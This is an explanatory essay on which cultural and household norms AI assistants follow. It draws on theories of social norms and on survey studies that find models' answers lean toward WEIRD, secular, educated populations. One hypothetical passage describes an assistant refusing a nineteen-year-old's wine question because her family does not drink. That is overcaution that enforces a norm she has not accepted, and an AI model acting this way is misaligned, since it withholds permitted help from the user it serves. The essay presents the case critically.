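# Whose norms an AI assistant should follow across households and cultures

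## Norms, cultures and the people an assistant serves

An AI assistant uses a large language model to answer questions and carry out tasks, and a company usually trains one such model for customers all over the world. Those customers disagree about table manners, what grown children owe their parents, religion, gender and politics. Many requests touch on these subjects without mentioning them, such as requests for a message to a mother-in-law, a menu for a work lunch or advice on moving out of home. Almost any answer follows some people's norms and goes against other people's. Companies therefore have to decide whose norms the assistant follows, and they make that decision through how they train the model even if they never discuss it.

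OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that it had reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. One of them is care, which includes "following relevant social and professional norms", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It is hard to decide which norms are relevant.

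An invented Malaysian family living in Melbourne shows why. The grandmother prays five times a day and eats only halal food (food permitted under Islamic law). Her son fasts during Ramadan but is otherwise not very observant. His wife is stricter than he is about food and more relaxed about nearly everything else. Their daughter is nineteen, goes to university and has a boyfriend her grandmother doesn't know about. Their son is fifteen and has little religious belief. The family shares an assistant on a kitchen speaker, and each person also has one on their phone.

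### What makes a rule a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri supplies a definition precise enough to work with. For Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, a rule R for situations of type S is a social norm in a population P if a large enough part of P knows the rule and prefers to follow it on two conditions:

1. Empirical expectations: each of these people believes that enough others in P follow R in situations of type S.
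2. Normative expectations: each believes that enough others in P think they ought to follow it. For some people this is sufficient, while others also need to believe that somebody may punish or reward them.

A person's preference for following a norm depends on their beliefs about what others do and expect. In the Melbourne kitchen, nobody starts eating until the grandmother has her food. The fifteen-year-old is hungry but waits because everyone else does and he knows they think he should. If the others started eating early, he would probably stop waiting within the week.

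The definition does not require people to like the norm. Bicchieri gives the example of a community in which many women dislike having to wear the veil and do not think anyone ought to wear it. They all wear it because each believes the others expect her to, and each may then take the others' veils as a sign of religious conviction. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Bicchieri also cites interviews with Oregon landlords in the early 1970s, who were all willing to rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would be.

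Behaviour alone is also a poor guide to which norms exist. Most people brush their teeth every morning, but they would do it whatever their neighbours did, so it is a shared habit rather than a norm. An observer can also miss a norm that does exist. Among the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers that the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied, people mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer to help and put them in debt. They did this because of a norm of returning favours, though an observer might never have seen anyone return one.

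This is a problem for a machine that has to learn norms by watching. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer model into a group of models that were debating exam questions. The group followed an arbitrary hidden rule, such as replacing the word "because" with the made-up word "brimble", and refused to share its reasoning with a newcomer that broke the rule. Newcomers that had only a memory of past debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even when a leading model powered them. Adding a component for working out norms helped, but unevenly. When the group also had meaningless quirks, the newcomers copied those along with the rule, and kept copying them when the researchers penalized it. The researchers chose strange rules so that the models couldn't rely on what they already knew. A family's norms look much more like things a model has read about, so an assistant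 may do better in a home than in this experiment. Still, Bicchieri's definition requires telling a rule from a quirk, which the models could not reliably do.

### Laws, preferences, values and conventions

Four other things are easy to confuse with norms.

| Kind | What keeps people to it | In the Melbourne household |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Officials can enforce a written rule | Everyone wears a seat belt in the car |
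| Personal preference | A person's own liking, whatever others do or think | The father drinks his tea without sugar |
| Value | A broad goal that guides conduct in many situations | Respect for elders |
| Convention | Everyone gains from doing the same thing, and another rule would have worked as well | The kitchen calendar puts the day before the month |

Laws carry formal penalties, whereas groups enforce norms informally, if at all. Bicchieri lists methods ranging from gossip to ostracism.

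The distinction between norms and values matters for an assistant because two families can hold the same value and keep opposite norms. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of values has been tested in dozens of countries, notes in *Understanding values* that values reach across particular actions and situations, while norms usually concern particular ones. One family may respect a grandmother by never contradicting her, while a grandmother in another family would feel insulted if people humoured her. Training a model to "be respectful" therefore doesn't specify how it should act in either household.

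A convention is a norm in a loose sense, one whose content is arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of putting the fork to the left of the plate. Unlike the norms in Bicchieri's definition, a convention gives people no temptation to break it. If a family writes the day first on its calendar, a member who writes the month first gains nothing, and the family could miss a dentist appointment.

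Clearing up after dinner can be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a brother and sister can each help or slip away, with payoffs taken from one of Bicchieri's examples: 3 each if both help, 1 each if neither does, and if only one helps, 0 for the helper and 4 for the other. Each does better by slipping away, whatever the other does. A norm of sharing the work changes how they rank the outcomes. Someone who follows the norm, and expects the other to follow it too, likes it best when both help. On Bicchieri's account, this new ranking lasts only as long as the expectations do, so if the brother slips away for a few evenings, his sister will start doing the same.

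Bicchieri grants that these categories blur in real life, including in this household. The Malay word *makcik*, "auntie", is an arbitrary sound, yet a child who leaves it out when speaking to an older woman gives offence. People can also do the same thing for different kinds of reasons. The grandmother avoids pork as a religious duty and would do so even if she lived alone, so for her it is closer to a moral rule, which does not depend on expectations about other people. Her grandson avoids pork at home because the family expects him to, and eats it at his friends' houses. An assistant cannot tell from the shopping list alone which reason someone has for avoiding pork.

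### Why culture is not nationality

Every norm belongs to a population, which Bicchieri says can be as small as a few people or as large as a nation. Culture, in this sense, is the set of norms, conventions and values that a group shares, and one person belongs to many groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists workers, parents, spouses, friends, club members and party supporters among the identities one person can hold at once, each with its own rules, and notes that theories of social identity do not predict which rules a person will follow when they conflict. For example, the nineteen-year-old is a granddaughter at home and a student on campus, and she is Malaysian and Australian in both places.

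An assistant can infer less about a person's values from their country than one might hope. In *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values*, Schwartz (2012) reports that across 82 countries, individuals differ substantially in which values they put first, while the average rankings of most groups are similar. The differences that matter in a household may well be between people from the same country.

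A group's norms also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models each person's values as a list of numbers, some for matters that concern the whole society and others for matters that concern only a subgroup, and lets the surrounding conditions shift over time. In a migrant family, the grandmother may keep norms from the town she left decades ago that her relatives there have since dropped.

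### The people around an assistant

The developer is the company that trains the model and writes its general rules. The deployer is the business, school or government that builds a product on the model and sets instructions for it. For the kitchen speaker, the deployer could be the firm that sells it. The user is the person currently giving the assistant instructions. An affected person gives the assistant no instructions but bears the consequences of what it does.

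The companies use other words for the deployer. OpenAI, confusingly, says "developer", which its *Model Spec* (2025) defines as a customer of its API, the connection through which other firms' software uses the model. The October 2026 revision kept the same division of roles, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version close to the old one in philosophy and in practice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says "operator". Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, group Anthropic, operators and users as "principals", whose instructions Claude should give weight to, and distinguish them from people whose interests count but whose instructions do not.

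These are roles, and people in a household switch between them all day. The grandmother is the user when she asks the speaker for prayer times, but an affected person ten minutes later when her grandson tells it to cancel her alarm. Askell and colleagues discuss Claude working as a translator for one side of a conversation. They write that the other person cannot give Claude orders, but Claude still owes that person honesty and consideration. The same would apply in this family whenever the daughter's phone translates between her and a Malay-speaking visitor.

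### Describing, adapting to and enforcing a norm

An assistant can describe a norm, adapt its own conduct to it, or help someone enforce it on another person. People who argue about "respecting local norms" often don't distinguish between these.

Suppose the grandmother believes that an unmarried woman should not go out alone with a man. The grandson asks the smart speaker why she minds so much, and the assistant explains. The grandmother asks her phone how to celebrate her granddaughter's birthday, and the assistant, taking her views into account, suggests a family lunch rather than a dinner for two. The father asks the assistant to search his daughter's calendar and tell him which evenings she spends with her boyfriend.

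The explanation needs little more than accuracy. Anthropologists explain norms they would never follow, and this does not commit them to relativism, the view that no standard stands above a group's own. The grandmother's own purpose in asking justifies the birthday suggestion. A wrong guess does little harm, because she can reject it and ask for another idea.

Neither reason justifies searching the calendar. Even if the family holds the norm and the father wants the help, the rule would still burden his daughter, who has not accepted it. Anyone defending the search has to make a claim about her, such as that a father has authority over a nineteen-year-old, that she agreed to the search, or that she is in danger.

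The boundaries between describing a norm, adapting to it and enforcing it are not firm, though. Since a norm consists largely of expectations, an assistant that tells the daughter over dinner what her family expects of her also adds to the pressure on her. If its description is out of date, it may help sustain a rule that most of the family has privately given up, with relatives misjudging one another as the Oregon landlords did. Adapting to a norm can also become enforcing it. Suppose the daughter asks her own phone which wine to take to a party, and the assistant declines because her family does not drink. Wynn and colleagues list silence, avoidance and withdrawing cooperation among the usual ways human groups punish a breach, and the assistant's refusal would feel much the same to her.

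### How a model comes by its tendencies

A model already favours some norms over others before anyone in a household uses it. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing, and it learns what the writers treat as ordinary, such as who pays for dinner or what one says at a funeral. Next, people rate the model's answers, and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they rate highly. Tomašev and colleagues call this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, arguably the most common approach to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The raters' own sense of what is polite can influence the model at this stage. Developers also train towards written rules. Askell and colleagues state that the constitution plays a crucial role in training Claude, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026)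 presents the Spec as a target that its models do not yet fully meet. OpenAI explains that training can lag behind a change in the rules, can accidentally teach something inconsistent with them, and can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. Researchers find that models' answers resemble those of some societies more than others, even though no one has to choose a culture for the model at any stage.

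### Questions the household raises

- The mother asks the kitchen speaker for a dinner recipe. Whose dietary rules does the assistant apply, when the grandmother eats only halal food and the grandson has been asking for bacon?
- The daughter asks her phone whether to introduce her boyfriend to the family. Whose views on dating should shape the advice: hers, her parents', her grandmother's, her friends', or whatever the model absorbed in training?
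- The father, in Melbourne, dictates a rude joke about a Malaysian politician for a chat group whose members mostly live in Kuala Lumpur. Which country's speech laws apply?
- The daughter's phone shares its calendar with the speaker, and a reminder comes due while the grandmother is making tea. Who may hear what?

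## Measuring which societies a model's answers resemble

When the daughter in the Melbourne family asks her phone about her boyfriend, the advice may reflect views the model absorbed in training. To find out whose views those are, researchers give the model a survey that thousands of people have already answered and see which groups' answers its own most resemble. Survey alignment is how closely a model's answers match those of a given population. A model has a cultural skew if its answers systematically resemble those of some societies or groups more than others.

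### From a questionnaire to a score

The procedure has four steps, and researchers make choices at each one. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) applied it to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

1. Choose the questions. The usual source is the World Values Survey (WVS), which has asked people in more than 90 countries about religion, family, politics and trust since 1981. Wightman and colleagues avoided it, because models have probably read its questions and results during training. They took 47 questions on values and opinions from the European Social Survey instead.
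2. Ask the model repeatedly, since its answer can change from one attempt to the next. They put each question 20 times, in English, without telling the model who to be.
3. Code the replies. A program matched each reply to a point on the survey's scale, and the most frequent answer counted as the model's. Refusals complicate this. Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave an unusable reply about a fifth of the time, and Mistral Large hardly ever did. The researchers dropped eight items that at least one model never answered. Most of these concerned controversial topics or particular institutions, so the comparison leaves out some of the matters people disagree about most.
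4. Compare the model's answers with people's.

For the last step they gave every person in the survey a score for every model:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\left(1 - \frac{|a_q - m_q|}{R_q}\right)$$

Here $a_q$ is the person's answer to question $q$, $m_q$ is the model's answer, $R_q$ is the number of answer options and $n$ is the number of questions. Suppose the grandmother and her granddaughter answered three of the questions, with these invented results:

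| Question | Options | Model | Grandmother | Her score | Granddaughter | Her score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Should children learn obedience above all? (1 = agree strongly, 5 = disagree strongly) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 − 3/5 = 0.40 | 4 | 1 − 0/5 = 1.00 |
| Is tradition important to you? (1 = very much like me, 6 = not like me at all) | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 − 2/6 = 0.67 | 4 | 1 − 1/6 = 0.83 |
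| Can you trust most people? (0 = no, 10 = yes) | 11 | 6 | 4 | 1 − 2/11 = 0.82 | 7 | 1 − 1/11 = 0.91 |
| Average | | | | 0.63 | | 0.91 |

The level of a score is hard to interpret. Answers at opposite ends of a five-option question still score 0.2, because they differ by only four steps and the formula divides by five. So a score of 0.6 doesn't mean agreement on 60% of the questions. Also, a model that always picks the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large both tended towards the middle, and they had the highest average scores of the ten models, 0.745 and 0.708. The lowest was 0.581. When Wightman and colleagues resampled the models' replies, the levels changed a good deal but the differences between groups of people stayed stable, so the differences are more useful than the levels.

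### The Western lean in early studies

The individual score is a recent refinement of earlier methods, which compared a model with whole populations. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compiled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the WVS and the Pew Research Center's international surveys. They compared the probability that one Anthropic model assigned to each option with the share of people in each country who chose it. They measured similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. On average across all the questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

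The model's answers could be far more one-sided than those of the public they most resembled. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave the strong economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41% of Americans, 49% of people in Turkey and 83% of Russians chose it.

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, asked one of OpenAI's GPT models WVS questions, 1,000 times each, and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. They measured the model's resemblance to each nation by correlating its answers with people's average answers across 262 survey items. They then compared resemblance with an existing index of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 of the nations. The correlation was −0.70, so resemblance tended to fall as cultural distance grew. The model was closest to the United States and Uruguay,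 and farthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Atari and colleagues concluded that the model was WEIRD, the acronym psychologists use for the Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies they have studied most.

Another test used a word-pairing task that doesn't involve opinions. Given the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in WEIRD societies more often pair hair with beard, which belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, which are used together. The model's pairings most resembled those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. But on some of the main dimensions along which nations differ, the model fell outside the human range, so it shouldn't be treated as a typical Dutch or American respondent. Atari said in IT Brief Australia's *AI may sound human...but whose values does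 it reflect?* (2026) that repeating the work with newer models, and with the questions in Spanish, left the results largely unchanged.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; final version 2024) gives the best-known picture of the skew. It uses the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two axes according to ten survey questions. One axis runs from survival values (concern with economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance, gender equality, concern for the environment). The other runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. Tao and colleagues put the same ten questions to five GPT models and plotted the answers among 107 countries and territories. All five models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units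 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The models varied more on the traditional–secular axis, with no trend over time.

### What happens when someone names a country

A deployer can try to correct the skew by telling the model which country to answer for, a technique called cultural prompting. Tao and colleagues told each model that it was an average person born and living in a given country, then asked the ten questions again. For GPT-4 and the two later models, this improved the fit for 71% to 81% of countries and territories. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

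For the other countries, naming the country had no effect on the fit or made it worse. With no instructions, GPT-4o's answers were already close to Finland's, at a distance of 0.20, but the distance rose to 2.43 when the model was told to answer as a Finn.

Durmus and colleagues found a likely reason for such misses, which is that asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country can move it toward a stereotype. They asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When asked how a Russian would answer, it gave "morally unacceptable" 73.9% and "morally acceptable" only 0.5%. In the survey, about 31% of Russians had chosen "unacceptable" and 42% "acceptable".

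Newer models place countries more accurately on the same map. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.6 Flash and the Chinese model Qwen3.6-Plus on 40 countries. When told which country to describe, the models generally placed it near its most recent position, but lagged by several years. They also understated how much values had changed over two decades and rarely reproduced reversals in the direction of a country's change.

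A country's average position also doesn't show how much people in it vary. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, surveyed more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and had models imitate members of the same communities. The imitations varied less than the real people did. They tended to match adults under 45 better than older ones, and in Singapore they matched the Chinese, Indian and Malay communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. Yao and colleagues also asked each person what they themselves valued and what they thought their community expected. Nearly everywhere, the imitations were closer to what people thought their community expected, which can differ from what they themselves value, as it did for Bicchieri's Oregon landlords. A model told to answer as a Malaysian may well describe what Malaysians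 think other Malaysians believe.

### Fifty thousand Europeans

Wightman and colleagues scored people individually, so they could compare groups within countries. Their data came from 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel, interviewed in 2023 and 2024. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Group differences were similar enough across the models that the researchers mostly report averages over all ten.

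Sweden had the highest average score and Bulgaria the lowest, with a gap of about 0.09. One step on a five-option question is worth 0.2, so if every question had five options, Bulgarians' answers would be, on average, a little under half a step further from the models' answers than Swedes' answers would be. That difference is modest on any single question, but it remains after averaging over dozens of them.

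Country produced the widest gap, and religion the next widest. Muslim and Eastern Orthodox respondents scored about 0.05 below Protestants, and more religious people generally scored lower. People who found it hardest to live on their household's income scored nearly 0.04 below those who found it easiest. Scores rose with education, with a noticeable jump between master's degrees and doctorates. Women scored about 0.01 above men. The skew that earlier studies found between rich and poor countries therefore also exists within European societies, in favour of better-off and better-educated people.

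The choice of questions may account for part of the religious gap. Several were about gay rights and gender equality, on which most models either refuse to answer or give answers that favour equal rights, so people with conservative views on those subjects will look distant from the models. A survey with more questions about helping neighbours might have produced a smaller gap. Wightman and colleagues also checked whether some groups scored low only because they tend to choose the ends of the scale. They scored an imaginary model that always chose the midpoint. The resulting group differences could not explain the real pattern, though a preference for extreme answers may contribute to it for some groups.

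If the pattern in Europe also holds in Australia, the grandmother in Melbourne would score lower than her granddaughter, as in the invented example. A developer who looked only at the Australian average would not notice the difference.

### Why a country is not a profile

Differences in who lives in Sweden and Bulgaria might explain the gap between them. Perhaps models simply resemble educated, secular people, and Sweden has more of them. Wightman and colleagues tested this by reweighting respondents until each country had roughly the same mix of 15 characteristics, including age, education, income and religion. They gave more weight to respondents who were unusual for their country but typical of the whole sample, and less to those typical only of their country.

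The gaps between countries hardly changed. The standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.0231 to 0.0228 for DeepSeek V4.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose graduates score 0.04 higher than non-graduates in both countries, and half of Swedes have degrees but only a third of Bulgarians. Education then accounts for 0.04 × (1/2 − 1/3), or less than 0.007, of a 0.09 gap between the countries. Equalizing the demographic mix can't remove much of the gap because the differences between demographic groups are fairly small and countries differ only partly in their mix. A Swede and a Bulgarian with the same education, income and religion still tend to answer differently. However, reweighting did not fully even out religious denomination, so religion may explain somewhat more than the figures suggest.

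Demographic categories can't fully replace countries, because an assistant that knew a user's age, schooling and faith would still lack some information that the user's country provides.

A single profile per country would still miss most of the variation between people. Wightman and colleagues measured how well country alone predicted a person's score. Country explained 7.3% of the variation between individuals for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other models. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, more than 70% of the variation was among people living in the same country. The 15 characteristics alone predicted scores about as well as country did, or somewhat worse. Combining them with country was clearly better, but explained at most 42.8% of the variation, for Claude Opus 4.7.

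These percentages describe how far people are from a model, which isn't quite the same as how far they are from each other, because two people can be equally far from a model in opposite directions. The result also depends on what counts as a value. On 21 questions about abstract personal values, such as the importance of tradition or success, country explained much less for most of the models. Countries seem to differ more in their opinions about practical and political matters, perhaps because people in one country share its politics and news.

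Yao and colleagues found something similar in Asia when they compared people directly, without a model. On a standard questionnaire about values, the average difference was 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture and 0.354 between cultures. A single profile for Malaysia would give the same values to the grandmother and her grandson who eats bacon, and a single profile for Japan would miss differences within the country nearly as large as those between Japan and its neighbours.

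### Africa, Asia, Latin America and models from elsewhere

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, looked beyond Europe, using the latest WVS data from 66 countries and regions, many in Africa, Asia and Latin America. They had eight models answer 144 questions by dividing 100% among the options. To compare the result with a country's answers, they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the Jensen–Shannon distance, which Durmus and colleagues used, it takes the order of the options into account. Suppose a model always answers "agree", everyone in one country strongly agrees and everyone in another strongly disagrees. The model is equally far from both countries by the Jensen–Shannon distance, but nearer the first by the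 Wasserstein distance.

The answers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, best fitted the United States (0.897 out of 1) and Chile (0.895). Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788) fitted worst, and Libya, Bangladesh, Jordan and China itself were also in the bottom six. GPT-4 and the other models showed much the same pattern. Mongolia and Slovakia scored surprisingly high, which suggests that the amount of text available in a language does not alone determine the fit.

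A high score can also be a coincidence, since a country whose opinions lie near the world average will look close to any set of answers near that average. Liu and colleagues therefore compared the model's closeness to each country with that of the average of all human answers. By that standard, DeepSeek-R1 fitted the United States about as well as expected, some developed countries better, and most countries, including Chile and Mongolia, worse.

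In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) had models answer as an average person from each of 20 countries. They then divided each country's actual distance from the world average by the model's error in portraying that country. A ratio below 1 means, roughly, that the world average would have been more accurate than the model's portrayal. The United States scored highest at 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, including Egypt (0.80), Indonesia (0.76), Tanzania (0.69) and Bangladesh (0.59).

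Five of their ten models came from American companies and five from Chinese ones, all from 2023 or 2024. Both groups portrayed Americans better than they portrayed Chinese people, and the Chinese models portrayed Americans better than the American models did. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) ran a smaller test with Gemma from the United States, Bielik from Poland and Qwen from China, each answering as various kinds of American, Polish and Chinese people. None favoured its home country, and Qwen did worst on the Chinese. Qwen was by far the smallest of the three models, which may partly explain its result.

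Those tests measure how well a model can imitate people. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, instead looked at what models answer by default, repeating the map exercise with twelve American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese models. Two refused too many questions for the researchers to place them. One of these, Meta's Llama 3.1, declined to say whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable. The other ten all landed in the self-expression half of the map, and this shared lean is more reliable than any one model's exact position. One small Chinese model, Yi-6B, landed almost exactly where Tao and colleagues had found the average GPT model. That match may be luck, because changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, as far as some countries lie from each other.

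Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) likewise found that a multilingual model's moral judgments matched those of people in WEIRD countries most closely. A deployer in Kuala Lumpur or Nairobi who buys a model from outside the United States may therefore still get the same skew.

### Where the skew comes from

A skew could enter during pretraining, when a model first learns from text, or during later training. Atari and colleagues think the text is the most likely source, because people outside WEIRD societies are less likely to be online and English dominates online text. Consistent with this, Sukiennik and colleagues found that models portray a country better when more web content exists in its main language. But the fit also improves with a country's GDP, and the United States is so far ahead on all of these measures that the effects of web content and GDP are hard to separate.

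*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) offers better, experimental evidence that pretraining has a lasting effect. It studied reward models, which developers train on people's preferences and then use to grade an assistant's answers. The researchers took ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama and had each one grade every word in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Gemma-based models gave relatively high grades to words about relationships, while the Llama-based models did so for words about achievement and independence. One developer had trained a Gemma version and a Llama version on the same preference data, and the top answer was "love" for the Gemma version and "freedom" for the Llama version.

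Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the pretrained models. It persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data, and it was hard to remove with more data. A leaning toward love or freedom doesn't link a model to a particular country, but it might affect advice to a nineteen-year-old about moving out of her parents' house.

Later training also matters. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced models' values through the stages of this training and found that training on example answers largely sets them. Preference training with widely used datasets then hardly changes them, because the preferred and rejected answers express similar values. When the researchers made the two kinds of answer differ sharply in values, preference training could override what the model had learned earlier.

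How people rate answers may explain why ordinary preference data is so weak in this respect. Yao and colleagues studied the reasons people gave for preferring one answer to another in conversations about values or controversial subjects. People mentioned agreement with the answer's values in only 11.4% of the comments, and helpfulness in 55.7%. This also fits Durmus and colleagues' finding, which surprised them, that the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled, even though their raters were mostly North American.

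Training material that does contain opinions can have a disproportionate effect on a model's answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three pretrained models on survey answers from pairs of American groups that disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied each group's share from 0% to 100%. On the questions that the training covered, if a clear majority of the examples matched one group, the model sided with that group even more often than the examples did. Letting a model reason before answering reduced this exaggeration. A further round of training on balanced examples could remove a model's preference for one group, but preference training on balanced data left most of it in place.

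Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model on a larger one's answers to ordinary tasks and found that the smaller model picked up the larger one's preferences, even though the material contained no explicit opinion questions. A skew could also spread this way from one company's models to another's, which might be one reason models from different countries look so alike.

None of these experiments varied the country that the text, the examples or the raters came from, so they cannot show how much each stage contributes to the lean towards Sweden and away from Bulgaria. A company that builds its assistant on an open model is likely to inherit some leanings it did not choose. Christian and colleagues advise treating the choice of a base model as a decision about values as much as performance.

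## Checking whether survey results predict behaviour

Suppose the firm that makes the kitchen speaker is choosing between two models, and one has a higher survey alignment score for Malaysia. That model would not necessarily suit the Melbourne family better. The score might have been different if the researchers had laid out the questions another way. The survey might also be a poor measure of what Malaysians value, and a model that answers a questionnaire like a Malaysian might still write emails like an American.

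### Changing the format of the questions

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions that people make when they rely on such scores: that results are stable across question formats, that alignment on some topics predicts alignment on others, and that prompts can reliably steer a model towards a culture. The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all from 2024 and early 2025.

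One test of stability used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a set compiled by Durmus and colleagues, and changed only the layout. The options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and the model had to reply with either an option's number or its words. The standard deviation between the answers of 15 countries was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, and changing the layout often had a larger effect. A model could therefore seem to move from one country's views to another's just because the options were listed in reverse order.

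An indirect test gave similar results. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the five models which they preferred. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect on the preference between long-term and short-term outlooks (0.77, on a scale from −1 to 1) and almost none on attitudes to hierarchy (0.015). Telling the model to judge as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach also changed some preferences. This is weaker evidence of instability, since a coach and a manager might reasonably disagree about a letter.

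Nguyen and Ahmad, whose twelve models included the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, measured instability with a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

The numerator of the ratio adds how much a model's answer varies when the question is repeated to how much it varies when the instructions are reworded. The denominator is how much the twelve models' average answers differ from one another. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs, which means that the noise was larger than the differences between models. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six questions out of ten, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's was above 1 on two. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were fairly steady overall, but 25 of 29 rewordings changed its answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable, usually by about one point on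 a ten-point scale.

Despite its name, $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ measures the spread between models, not between countries. If every model leans the same way, the spread is small and the ratio is high. A high ratio therefore makes it hard to tell one model from another, but it isn't evidence against the Western lean the models share. The speaker firm wants to know which of two models is closer to Malaysia, so a high ratio would be a problem for it.

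### Forced choices and open answers

Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, went further and removed the options altogether. They told five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to answer as a person from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States, and put the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map in four ways:

- with the survey's own options
- with the options in reverse order
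- as an open question, with an instruction to take a clear stance
- as an open question, with an invitation to answer freely

GPT-4o then matched each free answer to the nearest survey option. The researchers checked 200 of these matches by hand and agreed with about 96%.

When DeepSeek-R1 answered in English as a German, it matched the German survey answers on seven of ten questions with the original options, four with the options reversed, and three in each of the two open formats. Other models did better when they could answer freely. Kabir and colleagues conclude that models generally show stronger cultural alignment when they aren't forced to choose an option, because the original format gave the best exact match in only about 20% of cases with native-language prompts and 33% with English ones. But with four formats, each would come first about a quarter of the time by chance. In the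 Bangladeshi results, the scores for Bengali prompts also repeat those for English prompts, shifted by one format, for all five models, which looks like a copying error. The experiment is good evidence that the format affects how well models match survey answers, but only weak evidence that open questions bring models closer to people.

A missing neutral option can create a preference too. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between lives in different countries and reported that it valued some above others. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare 11 countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint, and it again favoured some over others. When they added "no preference", it chose that every time. Neither format necessarily shows what the model would do in practice. "No preference" may be a habit of polite evasion, and an assistant cannot always use it. For example, a smart speaker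 that has to suggest one dinner for the whole family has to favour somebody's food.

### Other topics and other countries

To test the second assumption, Khan and colleagues used a 24-question survey, based on the work of the psychologist Geert Hofstede, that scores countries on six dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. Each of the five models answered for 13 countries. The researchers grouped 65 countries by similarity on all six dimensions, then regrouped them using only some of the dimensions and checked whether the groups matched. With one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance. With most of the dimensions, the match score rose above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, though some of that rise is automatic because the two groupings then share most of their data.

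Real people's answers showed the same pattern, so this is a general weakness of short questionnaires, not one specific to language models. The test is also indirect, since it concerns how countries group together. Still, the speaker firm should not assume that a model matching Malaysians on religion will also match them on money or on caring for parents.

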